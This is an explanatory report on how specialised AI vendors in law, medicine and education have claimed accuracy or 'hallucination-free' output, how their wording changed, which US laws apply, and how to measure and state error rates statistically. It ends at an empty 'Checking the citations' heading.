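# Accuracy claims by specialised AI vendors: how to test them and how the law enforces them

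## What is sold, what is claimed and which laws apply

An accuracy claim is a vendor's statement, express or implied, about how often its product is right or wrong. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) tools to lawyers, doctors, universities and other professional buyers make many such claims, some with a figure and others with a phrase such as "hallucination-free". A hallucination is an output that states something false or cites a source that does not support it. Vendors often use the word more narrowly, so a claim that is true in the vendor's sense can badly mislead a buyer who understands the word more broadly. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reported hallucination rates between 17% and 33% for three legal research tools tested in spring 2024. The tools' makers had said that their methods avoided hallucinations.

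### The products and their buyers

A legal research assistant takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written answer with links to cases and statutes. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both launched assistants in late 2023. LexisNexis now sells its assistant as *Lexis+ with Protégé*. An expansion in October 2026 let users reach legal content, court dockets, their firm's own documents and a verification function from a single prompt box, according to The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). Investors valued Harvey, one of the two publishers' newer competitors, at $15.5 billion in September 2026, and its annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026).

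General AI companies also sell legal products. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all launched theirs between May and October 2026, and Ambrogi notes in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026) that all four connect to the specialist products lawyers already use. An answer may therefore depend on two companies' systems, so a buyer has to ask whose accuracy claim covers which part. Microsoft published no result on an independent legal benchmark. It published internal scores for the fluency, conciseness and relevance of its tool's contract edits, but an edit can have all three qualities and still get the law wrong.

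Clinical note writers, often called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic, a common records system, have adopted one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). In September 2026 the vendor Abridge won a place on a $775.7 million contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Pennic's *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (2026).

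Universities and publishers buy AI-text detectors, which score how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Some measure how predictable each word is, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text; others learn the difference from labelled samples of both. A detector can flag a person's own work as machine-written or pass machine text as human. Neither error is a "hallucination", because the detector generates no text. A single accuracy percentage does not show how many errors are of each kind.

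Buyers pay for accuracy because checking takes time. Suppose a legal memo takes three hours by hand, and a tool drafts it in a minute, but a lawyer then needs two hours to read every cited case. The tool saves about one hour. If the lawyer believes the citations need no checking, it saves about three, two of which come from the accuracy claim. The same applies in hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) cites a study at five academic medical centres that found only a modest fall in documentation time, with 0.49 more visits per clinician per week. It would not take much extra proofreading to cancel that time saving.

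Few buyers can check the claim. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard metrics, because reviewing the output took so much work that the firm could not easily measure any gain in efficiency. Most firms have less money than Paul Weiss and rely on what the vendor tells them.

### How a language model writes

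A language model is a program that writes text one word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, and no step in the process looks up facts.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models produce plausible falsehoods after this first stage of training. It compares writing with the easier task of sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid ones. It proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which the same model would missort statements, less two correction terms. Both terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Some facts, such as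 birthdays, follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The year and citation of an obscure case seem to be similar facts.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who optimise for the benchmark end up with a model that guesses.

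The analysis also covers models that search for documents. It does not prove that every system must hallucinate, since a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements. A vendor can lower its hallucination rate by having the product refuse more questions, so a buyer does not learn much from a rate quoted without the share of refusals.

### What retrieval adds, and where errors still enter

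Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the vendors' main answer to this problem. A search component first selects the passages that best match the question from a collection of documents, such as a database of judgments. Many systems do this by converting the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts are similar. The language model then receives the selected passages with the question and writes an answer from both. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. When asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model on its own produces whatever year its training makes likely, while a RAG system finds the case record first and then gives the date.

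This helps, but each step can fail. The search may fetch the wrong document, because similar wording does not reliably indicate legal relevance. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It cited a real case that another judge had decided. The plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times, which probably explains the match. Legal search can also require legal reasoning before it begins. A question about whether to dismiss a suit over a plane crash is really about negligence, and a system that searches for "motion to dismiss" returns bankruptcy and patent cases.

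Sometimes the search finds a relevant source, but the answer misstates it. Westlaw's assistant stated that a court had recognised that players of the online game Second Life own the intellectual property in what they make there. The cited passage only reported an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Confusing a party's position with the court's ruling is an elementary mistake for a lawyer, and a reader cannot notice it without opening the judgment.

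Out-of-date law is even harder to catch. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the standard for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled the source of that test, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive mark in LexisNexis's own citation checker. But *Reynolds* described *Casey*, and the answer repeated that description as current law. A rule from the wrong state or court produces the same kind of error. Similar problems occur in medicine, where the review *Large language models in healthcare* lists incomplete, outdated and irrelevant sources among the ways RAG fails.

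The model can also write things that appear in none of the passages. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, whose company Isaacus sells one of the search models they tested, propose an order for sorting these failures:

1. If the answer contains material that the retrieved passages do not support, they call it a hallucination.
2. If the passages support the answer but it is wrong, and the search missed the relevant passage, they call it a retrieval error.
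3. If the search did find the relevant passage and the answer is still wrong, they call it a reasoning error.

The scheme helps an engineer decide which component to fix. It is less useful to a customer, who seldom sees exactly which passages reached the model. It also defines hallucination narrowly, since an answer that accurately repeats the wrong document counts as a retrieval error.

Newer products run several rounds of search and writing before they answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these agent-style systems, warns that a false statement from an early round can become the basis for later searches, so the error spreads. Some systems have the model review its own work, but that review depends on the same fallible model.

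A basic AI scribe works from the recorded conversation and needs no library of documents. It first turns speech into text, which anyone can check against the recording. It then selects what belongs in the record, a step that requires judgment, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology. *Beyond human ears* lists the typical failures: recording an examination that never took place, leaving out a symptom and misinterpreting a remark. Omissions matter when reading vendors' claims because a count of hallucinations can miss them. A note that leaves out a drug allergy, for example, may contain no false sentence. The distinction between scribes and research tools is also becoming less clear. In August 2026, Abridge made an assistant that draws on the patient's chart available across more than 300 health systems, according to Pennic's *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide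 Across 300+ Health Systems* (2026).

### Correct, grounded and misgrounded

Magesh and colleagues judge whether an answer is correct and whether its sources support it. A correct answer is factually right and relevant to the question, even if it is only partial. An incorrect answer contains any factual error. They then check the sources of the correct answers. An answer is grounded if its key statements cite relevant and valid legal sources that support them, ungrounded if those statements have no citation, and misgrounded if they cite a source that does not support them or does not apply.

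The paper illustrates the labels with hypothetical answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) recognised that right, while *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) concerns the rights of suspects in police custody.

| Answer | Label | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | No |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | No; counts as incomplete |
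| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct but misgrounded | Yes |
| No such right exists | Incorrect | Yes |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | No; counts as incomplete |

Vendors and critics disagree about the *Miranda* row. The answer is right and the case exists, so on the narrowest definition it is not a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool which cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would then count as "hallucination-free", which is absurd. This seems right for legal work, where a lawyer needs the authority as much as the conclusion. They admit that some answers are hard to classify. For example, they count a citation to an overruled decision as misgrounded, even though it can give a researcher a useful place to start.

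"Grounded" has a second meaning that favours vendors. Computer scientists generally call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents the system supplied, whether or not those documents were any good. Butler and Butler use the word this way. Under this definition, an answer that accurately summarises a case from the wrong state is grounded, although a lawyer who has to rely on it would call it misgrounded.

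Definitions also vary in how they treat unsupported statements. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) count a statement as hallucinated if the evidence does not support it, even when nothing contradicts it. They also report a stricter figure that counts only contradictions. For clinical notes, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes hallucinations as clinically relevant inaccuracies with no basis in the original data, and treats omissions separately.

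### Who can act against a false claim

In the United States, five kinds of party can challenge an accuracy claim, but only if it is definite enough for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Vaguer praise is puffery, which is legal. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, must show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, or that the vendor lacked substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. A state attorney general must show a false, misleading or deceptive practice under that state's consumer protection statute, but usually need not prove that any particular buyer relied on it. A competitor who sues under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, must show that an advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact that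 was likely to influence buyers and that harmed the competitor's sales or reputation. A customer must show a resulting loss and either that the statement became part of the bargain and the product fell short of it, or that the customer justifiably relied on a misrepresentation. A disclaimer in the contract may block or limit the customer's case. An investor who sues for securities fraud must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, and that the investor relied on it in buying or selling shares and lost money as a result.

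## Working out what an accuracy claim asserts

To judge an accuracy claim, a buyer first has to work out what would make it false. Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, a post on LexisNexis's website from spring 2024, wrote that the product "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations connected to source documents". A lawyer in a hurry could easily take that as a promise about the answers, but it only covers the links. Six questions help to bring out such differences:

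1. What are the exact words? Headlines and salespeople shorten them, so it is worth keeping a dated copy of the page, the slides and the emails.
2. What does the vendor describe as accurate? It could be the answers, the citations, the underlying database or the company's own testing.
3. What is the denominator? An error rate per citation can look very different from an error rate per answer.
4. Under what conditions does the claim hold? It may cover only some kinds of question, or only work that a lawyer has already checked.
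5. Which version of the product does it describe, and on what date?
6. What qualifies the claim, and where does the qualification appear? A buyer is more likely to see a warning in the same sentence than one in the contract.

### The LexisNexis claim and the fictional judge

Wellen claimed accuracy only for linked citations, so the denominator is linked citations. Wellen called unlinked citations rare and told users to review them. Jeff Pfeifer, a LexisNexis product chief, confirmed this reading in a statement to Legal Dive, explaining that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation.

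The post stated no conditions and named no version. The version matters because, according to Pfeifer, LexisNexis released a new version of its retrieval system in late April 2024 that addressed many of the problems the Stanford researchers had found. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, a 2026 comparison of archived web pages, calls it foolish to cite the 2024 results against today's much better tools. A test of an old version can show that an old claim was false, but it is weak evidence about a new claim.

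Anyone who read the whole post could easily find the qualifications. Wellen wrote that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy and that the company's promise was "not perfection". The October 2023 launch announcement was less clear. LexisNexis put "hallucination-free" in the headline, but wrote further down that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations". That sentence defines hallucinations narrowly, as invented content, and also weakens the promise from no hallucinations to fewer hallucinations.

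Read narrowly, the claim is that every link leads to a real document. An answer can meet that standard and still be wrong, as the one about Judge Luther A. Wilgarten shows. Lexis+ AI attributed *Luther v. Locke* to this fictional judge. The case is a real 2010 decision of a federal court in Virginia, but according to Magesh and colleagues, Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. They had asked for a notable opinion, and they report that the court never published this one and that only one decision outside the case's own history has cited it. The answer also described the plaintiff as appealing a decision by Judge Ellis, which suggests a third author and contradicts the answer's own first sentence. The tool therefore scored one out of one if we count real citations, but zero out of one if we count correct answers.

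Lawyers cite a case to show that it supports a point, so they would naturally take a "hallucination-free" citation to be one that does. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, points out that a link shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence or is still good law. Early readers seem to have taken the claim broadly. The headline of LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) also mentioned hallucination-free "answers", although the article correctly tied the phrase to linked citations. The headline of an article for in-house lawyers, Today's General Counsel's *Lexis+ AI Transforms Legal Work but Does Not Hallucinate*, did not mention citations. Two headlines are limited evidence of what buyers understood, but both outlets write for a legal audience.

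LexisNexis could reasonably reply that lawyers are used to reading qualifying words and could have noticed "linked". A promise that the cases exist also had some value in 2023, when a New York lawyer had just faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. But a link into LexisNexis's own database can hardly lead to a case that does not exist. If "hallucination-free" promises only that the linked cases exist, it adds almost nothing to "linked", and a buyer could fairly assume that the company meant it to add something.

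### How the vendors changed their wording

LexisNexis later rewrote the post. The new version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), promises that linked citations are "verified and reliable" and no longer includes the phrase "100% hallucination-free". The British version, Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, promises only that "all results have linked legal citations", which is a claim about the presence of links, not about accuracy. According to LLRX, the web address of the American post still contained the old phrase in 2026, and the Australian version still had the original title.

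A LexisNexis sign-on page still advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" in a copy archived in February 2026, so LLRX is too generous in concluding that the company has apparently stopped making the claim. LexisNexis had by then also given users more cautious advice. In an August 2025 post, it told them to trust only linked citations and to vet each one before using it (LexisNexis, 2025).

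Casetext, which built the legal assistant CoCounsel, went much further. It wrote in 2023 that CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", in a passage that Magesh and colleagues preserved. The claim covers everything the product writes, without conditions, and implies an error rate of zero. Casetext justified it by saying that it had limited CoCounsel to reliable sources. Its article *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys, thousands of hours* explained that engineers had "instructed" the system to base its answers on passages from the database or not to answer, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". But a language model can misread a passage it has been told to rely on. The same article mentions an alert process that flags "potential inaccuracies" before users see them, which would be unnecessary if there were no opportunity for error.

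Casetext's accuracy claim became weaker after Thomson Reuters bought the company in 2023 for $650 million. In ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem?*, from autumn 2024, Casetext's co-founder Pablo Arredondo said that retrieval "substantially reduces hallucinations" and that AI "is not infallible, even when not hallucinating". The article gives an example of the kind of error the second phrase can cover. Jeffrey Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer, used CoCounsel for several months. According to the article, it did not hallucinate, but it cited an appellate opinion without mentioning that the state's supreme court had reversed it. Magesh and colleagues count reliance on an overruled decision as a hallucination, so the disagreement is about what the word means, and the danger to the client is the same under either definition.

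Critics often quote Thomson Reuters as having written "We avoid [hallucinations]", where the bracketed word replaces "that". In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, the product director Erik Lindberg first described ChatGPT's hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false", then said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Read strictly, this covers only completely false answers, so a mostly correct answer with one wrong rule would not contradict it. Lindberg made a stronger claim in the rest of the sentence, promising checks that "ensure our answers are grounded in good law". To a lawyer, good law is law that no later decision or statute has displaced, so a single answer resting on an overruled case would disprove that claim. The page also included two instructions to check the sources.

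Other executives made bolder statements. In Thomson Reuters' *Generative AI Insights from Joel Hron*, Hron was asked whether the company's tool would produce fake citations as ChatGPT had. Hron answered "No", then explained that retrieval "helps us reduce errors". That explanation supports only the claim that the tool would produce fake citations less often, but the question was whether it would produce them at all. In February 2024 another executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", according to Magesh and colleagues.

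After the Stanford results came out, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote for Thomson Reuters that the tool's accuracy was "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had settled their disagreements. This is much better than "we avoid that", since Dahn gives a rate and a condition and describes the grading. The figure depends heavily on the condition, though. Dahn suggested that the Stanford test included kinds of question that customers rarely or never ask, and an outsider cannot check this without seeing the customers' questions. A 90% rate also means that about one answer in ten is wrong, while the notice inside the product warned that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies".

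By August 2024, Dahn (2024) was advising people in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* to stop using the word "hallucination", because vendors and critics often limit it to fabrication, while customers care at least as much about citations of real cases that do not fit the question. Dahn added that lawyers would still need to check every answer even at an error rate of 1%. If Dahn is right, lawyers would have to keep checking at any accuracy a vendor is likely to reach, and would lose much of the time saving that makes accuracy worth paying for.

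vLex, which sells a research assistant called Vincent, began with claims as broad as Casetext's. Ed Walters, its chief strategy officer, said that because answers could come only from the search results, the design "solves the hallucination problem", according to LawSites' *vLex Fastcase Unveils Beta Version of Its Global Multi-Language Generative AI* (2023). ABA Journal's *vLex releases new generative AI legal assistant* reported the company's promise of "no hallucinations", on the ground that Vincent drew only on real cases. A vLex speaker extended the claim to competitors as well in the Institute for Justice's *Short Circuit 313 Transcript* (2024), naming products from Casetext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis before saying that "these tools don't hallucinate". All three statements infer true answers from real sources, and the Wilgarten answer shows why that inference fails. vLex's main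 marketing page was more careful, promising that only real cases and materials would appear. LLRX found that the company replaced this passage after mid-2024 with the advice to "trust but verify".

Smaller vendors did much the same. CourtAid, whose tool an Australian lawyer used before filing false citations, wrote in December 2023 that it was "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination". It does not seem to have repeated the claim, although the post is still online. The start-up UnlikelyAI led its website with "hallucination-free" in mid-2025, a year after the Stanford results, and later removed the phrase.

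Some companies were careful from the start. LLRX found little evidence that Harvey had ever promised output without hallucinations and none that its competitor Legora had, though few archived copies of Legora's site were usable. In 2024 Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* presented a benchmark and reported that Harvey's own models produced "74% of a final, expert lawyer-quality work product". The benchmark scored sourcing separately, because a model can be right without showing where its answer came from. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024) welcomed the disclosure and noted that two smaller companies, Paxton and Screens, had published accuracy scores that summer. Harvey's figure does not mean that 74% of answers were correct, and a memo could be 74% complete and still contain a serious mistake.

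All of this history comes from written marketing. LLRX suspects that salespeople and trainers made more optimistic claims in person, which web archives would not show.

### Puffery, checkable statements, figures and proof

Once the meaning of a claim is clear, the next step is to identify what kind of claim it is, because that determines what evidence the vendor should have. A useful test for puffery, meaning praise too vague to rely on, is whether anyone could describe a result that would prove the statement wrong. Thomson Reuters' *Why source quality determines AI reliability in legal work* calls CoCounsel Legal "the most trusted all-in-one AI solution". It is hard to say what would disprove that, although a survey of users might come close. Courts decide case by case whether a statement is puffery.

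An extravagant claim is not necessarily puffery. Business Law Today (2024) called the LexisNexis and Westlaw statements "extravagant claims", but "100%" and "does not make up facts" are specific enough that one counterexample would disprove them.

The text around a slogan can also make it definite. Clio, which now owns vLex, published the post *Any legal AI can generate answers. Ours can defend them* on April 20, 2026 to accompany posters in New York. "Ours can defend them" would probably be puffery on a poster. But in the post, Clio explains that defending an answer means being able to trace it to its source, and it makes a claim an engineer could test, that Vincent's references lead back to real case law and not to "something the model invented".

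Checkable statements are common in current marketing. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI in courts* says of CoCounsel Legal that "every answer includes verifiable citations". Clio announced a product due for general release in November 2026 and wrote that every research output includes citations to primary sources and a check on whether the cited law is still valid. One answer without a citation would disprove either statement. But an answer can contain a valid citation and still be wrong, so a buyer who confirms these claims learns about the product's format but not its accuracy.

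When a claim gives a rate, readers tend to assume that somebody measured it. Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom*, which was online in August 2026, contrasts "accuracy rates of 60-70%" for public AI tools with "95%+ accuracy rates when built on curated legal databases". It is unclear what is 95% accurate. The page gives the figure for a "professional-grade content approach" and presents CoCounsel Legal as an example, but does not explicitly attribute the figure to that product. It gives no denominator, test, version or date of measurement. Dahn's lower figure of 90% was more informative. Such figures carry legal risk. Texas, for example, investigated a medical AI company over its advertised hallucination rate.

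A vendor makes an establishment claim when it says or implies that tests or studies prove what it claims, so the evidence has to match the claim. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* quotes Walters as saying that a study "adds proof" that Vincent's safeguards "protect users from hallucinated sources". The study appears to be the trial that Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* cites in 2026, in which 137 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent, with a general model or without AI. Clio reports that Vincent improved their work "without increasing hallucination rates above those of students working without AI". That rate describes the work students handed in after they had a chance to catch mistakes, not how often Vincent itself was wrong. The students also used an earlier version of Vincent. The trial can support a claim about supervised use, which may well be what a law firm cares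 about most, but it cannot support "Vincent does not hallucinate".

Clio does not make that claim. It says on the same page that retrieval "doesn't eliminate hallucinations—no current AI system can", and its definition of a hallucination includes citing a real case for a proposition the case does not support. Before Clio owned the product, vLex sold it in 2023 as having "no hallucinations". No vendor could truthfully promise that of a legal AI product under the definition Clio now uses.

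### "Trusted", "grounded" and "verified"

As vendors stopped using "hallucination-free", they began using less absolute terms. These are harder to classify because each has a modest meaning that the vendor can defend and a stronger one that the buyer is likely to understand.

| Word | The vendor's reading | The buyer's likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Many customers use the underlying database | The answers are safe to rely on |
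| Grounded | The model wrote from documents that the search supplied | The cited authority supports the answer and is still law |
| Verified | The cited case exists | Somebody checked this answer |

Calling a product "trusted" is usually puffery, but it can mislead when a statistic comes with it. Thomson Reuters writes that CoCounsel Legal draws on "the same trusted content" that 99.6% of Fortune 500 companies rely on. The percentage measures how many companies use the content, but a reader could easily take it as the accuracy of the answers. Thomson Reuters knows how buyers hear such words, since its *What does reliability mean when it comes to legal AI?* observes that most people who hear "reliable" think "doesn't hallucinate".

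A claim that an answer is "grounded" can be checked only once the vendor says what the answer is grounded in. "Grounded in good law" was a strong promise about the content of the answer, but "grounded in authoritative content" may mean only that the system searched a reputable database.

"Verified" is the riskiest of the three for a vendor because it implies that a check took place. In the rewritten LexisNexis post, Wellen says the check behind "verified legal citations" "confirms the cases it cites are real". *Luther v. Locke* would pass that check. O'Leary goes further in *Inside CoCounsel Legal*, a Thomson Reuters article, writing that the product's outputs "are thoroughly verified by teams of professionals". The article later describes a team that evaluates outputs before launch, so the professionals verified samples during testing, and nobody has verified the answer on the customer's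 screen. A buyer could reasonably take the claim to mean that a lawyer reads each answer before it appears. O'Leary also writes that the team works to make outputs "free of harmful hallucinations", which describes an aim and leaves the company to decide which hallucinations are harmful.

Vendors criticise one another's use of the word "verified". Clio argues that a "verification layer" added to a general model is inferior to its own "verified foundation". It says it has heard from lawyers whose tools invented citations with the verification feature switched on, but it names neither the tools nor the lawyers. Clio uses "verified" to describe its legal database, so its AI could still misread a verified case. A buyer can ask any of these vendors to state in writing whether "verified" means that the cited case exists, that it is still good law, or that it supports the sentence that cites it.

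## How to measure an error rate and state it

Anyone testing an accuracy claim first has to define an error and choose the denominator for the error rate. The tester then draws questions from real use, has experts grade the answers without knowing which product generated them, and measures how often the experts agree. The published result should include the product's version and the uncertainty in the figure. Some of these choices can change the figure severalfold, even when everyone involved is honest.

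Testers have to define an error before they see the results, or they can pick the definition that makes the product look best. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to write down precisely what they are measuring before they run any tests. The guidance comes from nine countries and the European Union. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions with an outside body in March 2024, before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong.

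### What counts as an error, and out of what

Das and colleagues tested eight systems on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a national civil code. One system, which combined GPT-5 with an embedding search, made at least one unsupported statement in 36.2% of its GDPR answers. When the researchers counted only statements that the evidence contradicted, the rate was 5.3%. A vendor could call either number its hallucination rate. The higher number better reflects how much checking a lawyer has to do, because an unsupported statement needs checking even if it turns out to be true.

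The denominator matters just as much. When GPT-5 used a keyword search instead, 1.5% of its statements about the GDPR were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The second figure is higher because an average answer had about 18 statements.

If errors are independent and each statement has a probability *p* of being wrong, a document with *k* statements has no errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a 1% error rate and 40 statements, that is 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so about 33% of documents contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster, though. The share of documents affected could be as low as 1%, if every statement in each faulty document were wrong, or as high as 40%, if no document had more than one error. A vendor's claim that "99% of statements are correct" therefore means only that between 1% and 40% of such documents contain an error.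 The GPT-5 result of 20.1% of answers is close to the roughly 24% that independence would predict.

Counting errors per answer instead of per statement can reverse a ranking, so two vendors could each truthfully advertise the more accurate product. On the GDPR questions, GPT-4 with keyword search had a lower error rate per statement than the open model Mixtral with embedding search, 2.9% against 4.7%. But 30.9% of GPT-4's answers contained an error, against 21.5% of Mixtral's, because GPT-4's answers were more than twice as long.

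A vendor should publish both rates and the average length of an answer. It should also leave trivial statements out of the count, because padding answers with true but useless sentences would otherwise lower the rate. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose counting only "consequential" claims, those that could change what the user does if they were false. These would include a filing deadline but not a remark that deadlines vary.

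### Questions and graders

The best test questions are a random sample of the questions customers ask. One of the systems that Das and colleagues tested on the civil code was a small open model with keyword search. It made an unsupported statement in 26.2% of answers to questions typical of legal experts and 80.0% of answers to questions typical of ordinary citizens. A vendor that tested such a system on lawyers' questions and then sold it to the public would badly understate its error rate.

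Usually only the vendor knows what customers ask. Magesh and colleagues wrote a deliberately varied and difficult set of 202 questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as vendors claimed. They say their results do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Dahn's objection that Westlaw customers rarely ask such questions is therefore a fair reason to doubt that the rate applies to ordinary work, but it does not help a vendor that promised no hallucinations at all.

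Graders need legal or medical training, and they should not see the product's name or one another's marks. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth grader mark 48 answers again, using only the written criteria. The new marks matched the old ones on 41 answers, or 85.4%. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who each mark 90% of answers correct at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

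kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 37% of answers by chance alone. A kappa of 0.77 is good for hand-graded legal work. Still, the graders differed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of two or three percentage points between products could easily come from the grading.

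### How much a sample proves

The lowest hallucination rate in the Stanford tests was about 17% on 202 questions. The quick formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of questions. It gives 11.8% to 22.2%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples and low rates, gives 12.4% to 22.8%. To halve the interval's width, the tester needs four times as many questions.

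This calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A buyer wants to know the second, which needs a wider interval because another set of questions might have been harder. Two models can differ clearly on the test without good evidence that they differ in general. Asking the same 202 questions five times does little to narrow the wider interval, because the 1,010 answers still cover only 202 questions.

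When a test finds no errors in *n* independent outputs, the true error rate may still be above zero, and its 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3 at the bound. A vendor with 500 error-free outputs can say that its error rate is probably below 0.6%, or about 1 in 167.

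To support a claim of fewer than 1 error per 100,000 outputs, a vendor therefore needs about 300,000 outputs without a single error. One error raises the requirement to about 474,000. If an expert took ten minutes over each output, checking 300,000 of them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A vendor that makes such a claim has almost certainly relied on automated grading or has not done the test. The vendor also needs to specify the unit it is counting, because a rate of 1 error per 100,000 statements would mean an error in about 1 of every 2,500 documents with 40 statements each.

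### When the graders make mistakes

If 10 of every 1,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of them, they will report 7 per 1,000, understating the error rate by 30%. The tester can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs, then divide the reported rate by the catch rate to correct it (7 / 0.7 = 10). With a 70% catch rate, the vendor also needs about 430,000 outputs with no detected errors, rather than 300,000, to support the same claim.

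Graders also mark correct answers as wrong, and this can matter more when errors are rare. If the same reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the 990 good outputs, they report about 10 false errors on top of the 7 real ones, and the rate rises to 17 per 1,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a standard correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Rearranged for error rates, it is:

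true error rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here *c* is the share of real errors the grader catches, and *f* is the share of correct answers it wrongly rejects. In the example, (0.0169 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) gives the true rate of 1%.

To estimate *c* and *f*, the tester needs a set of answers that both people and the machine have graded. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points required about 200 such answers, even with an unlimited number of answers graded only by machine. A vendor that uses automated grading should publish the human check too, because without it a buyer cannot tell whether the reported rate is too low or too high.

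### Why "98% accurate" needs a base rate

The same arithmetic shows why a single accuracy figure is of so little use in judging an AI-text detector. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a language model, and the detector correctly classifies 98% of the human-written essays and 98% of the AI-written ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 98 | 2 | 100 |
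| Human-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 116 essays, and 18 of those flags are wrong. A flagged student therefore has about a 15% chance of being innocent, more than seven times the 2% that the accuracy figure suggests. If only 1% of the essays were AI-written, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, even with the same detector.

A program can have a high overall accuracy score without detecting anything. If 2% of texts are AI-written, a program that never flags any text is right 98% of the time. Vendors should therefore publish the share of human texts their detector wrongly flags and the share of AI texts it misses. A buyer can then combine these rates with its own estimate of how common AI writing is to work out what share of flags are likely to be correct.

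### Checking the citations

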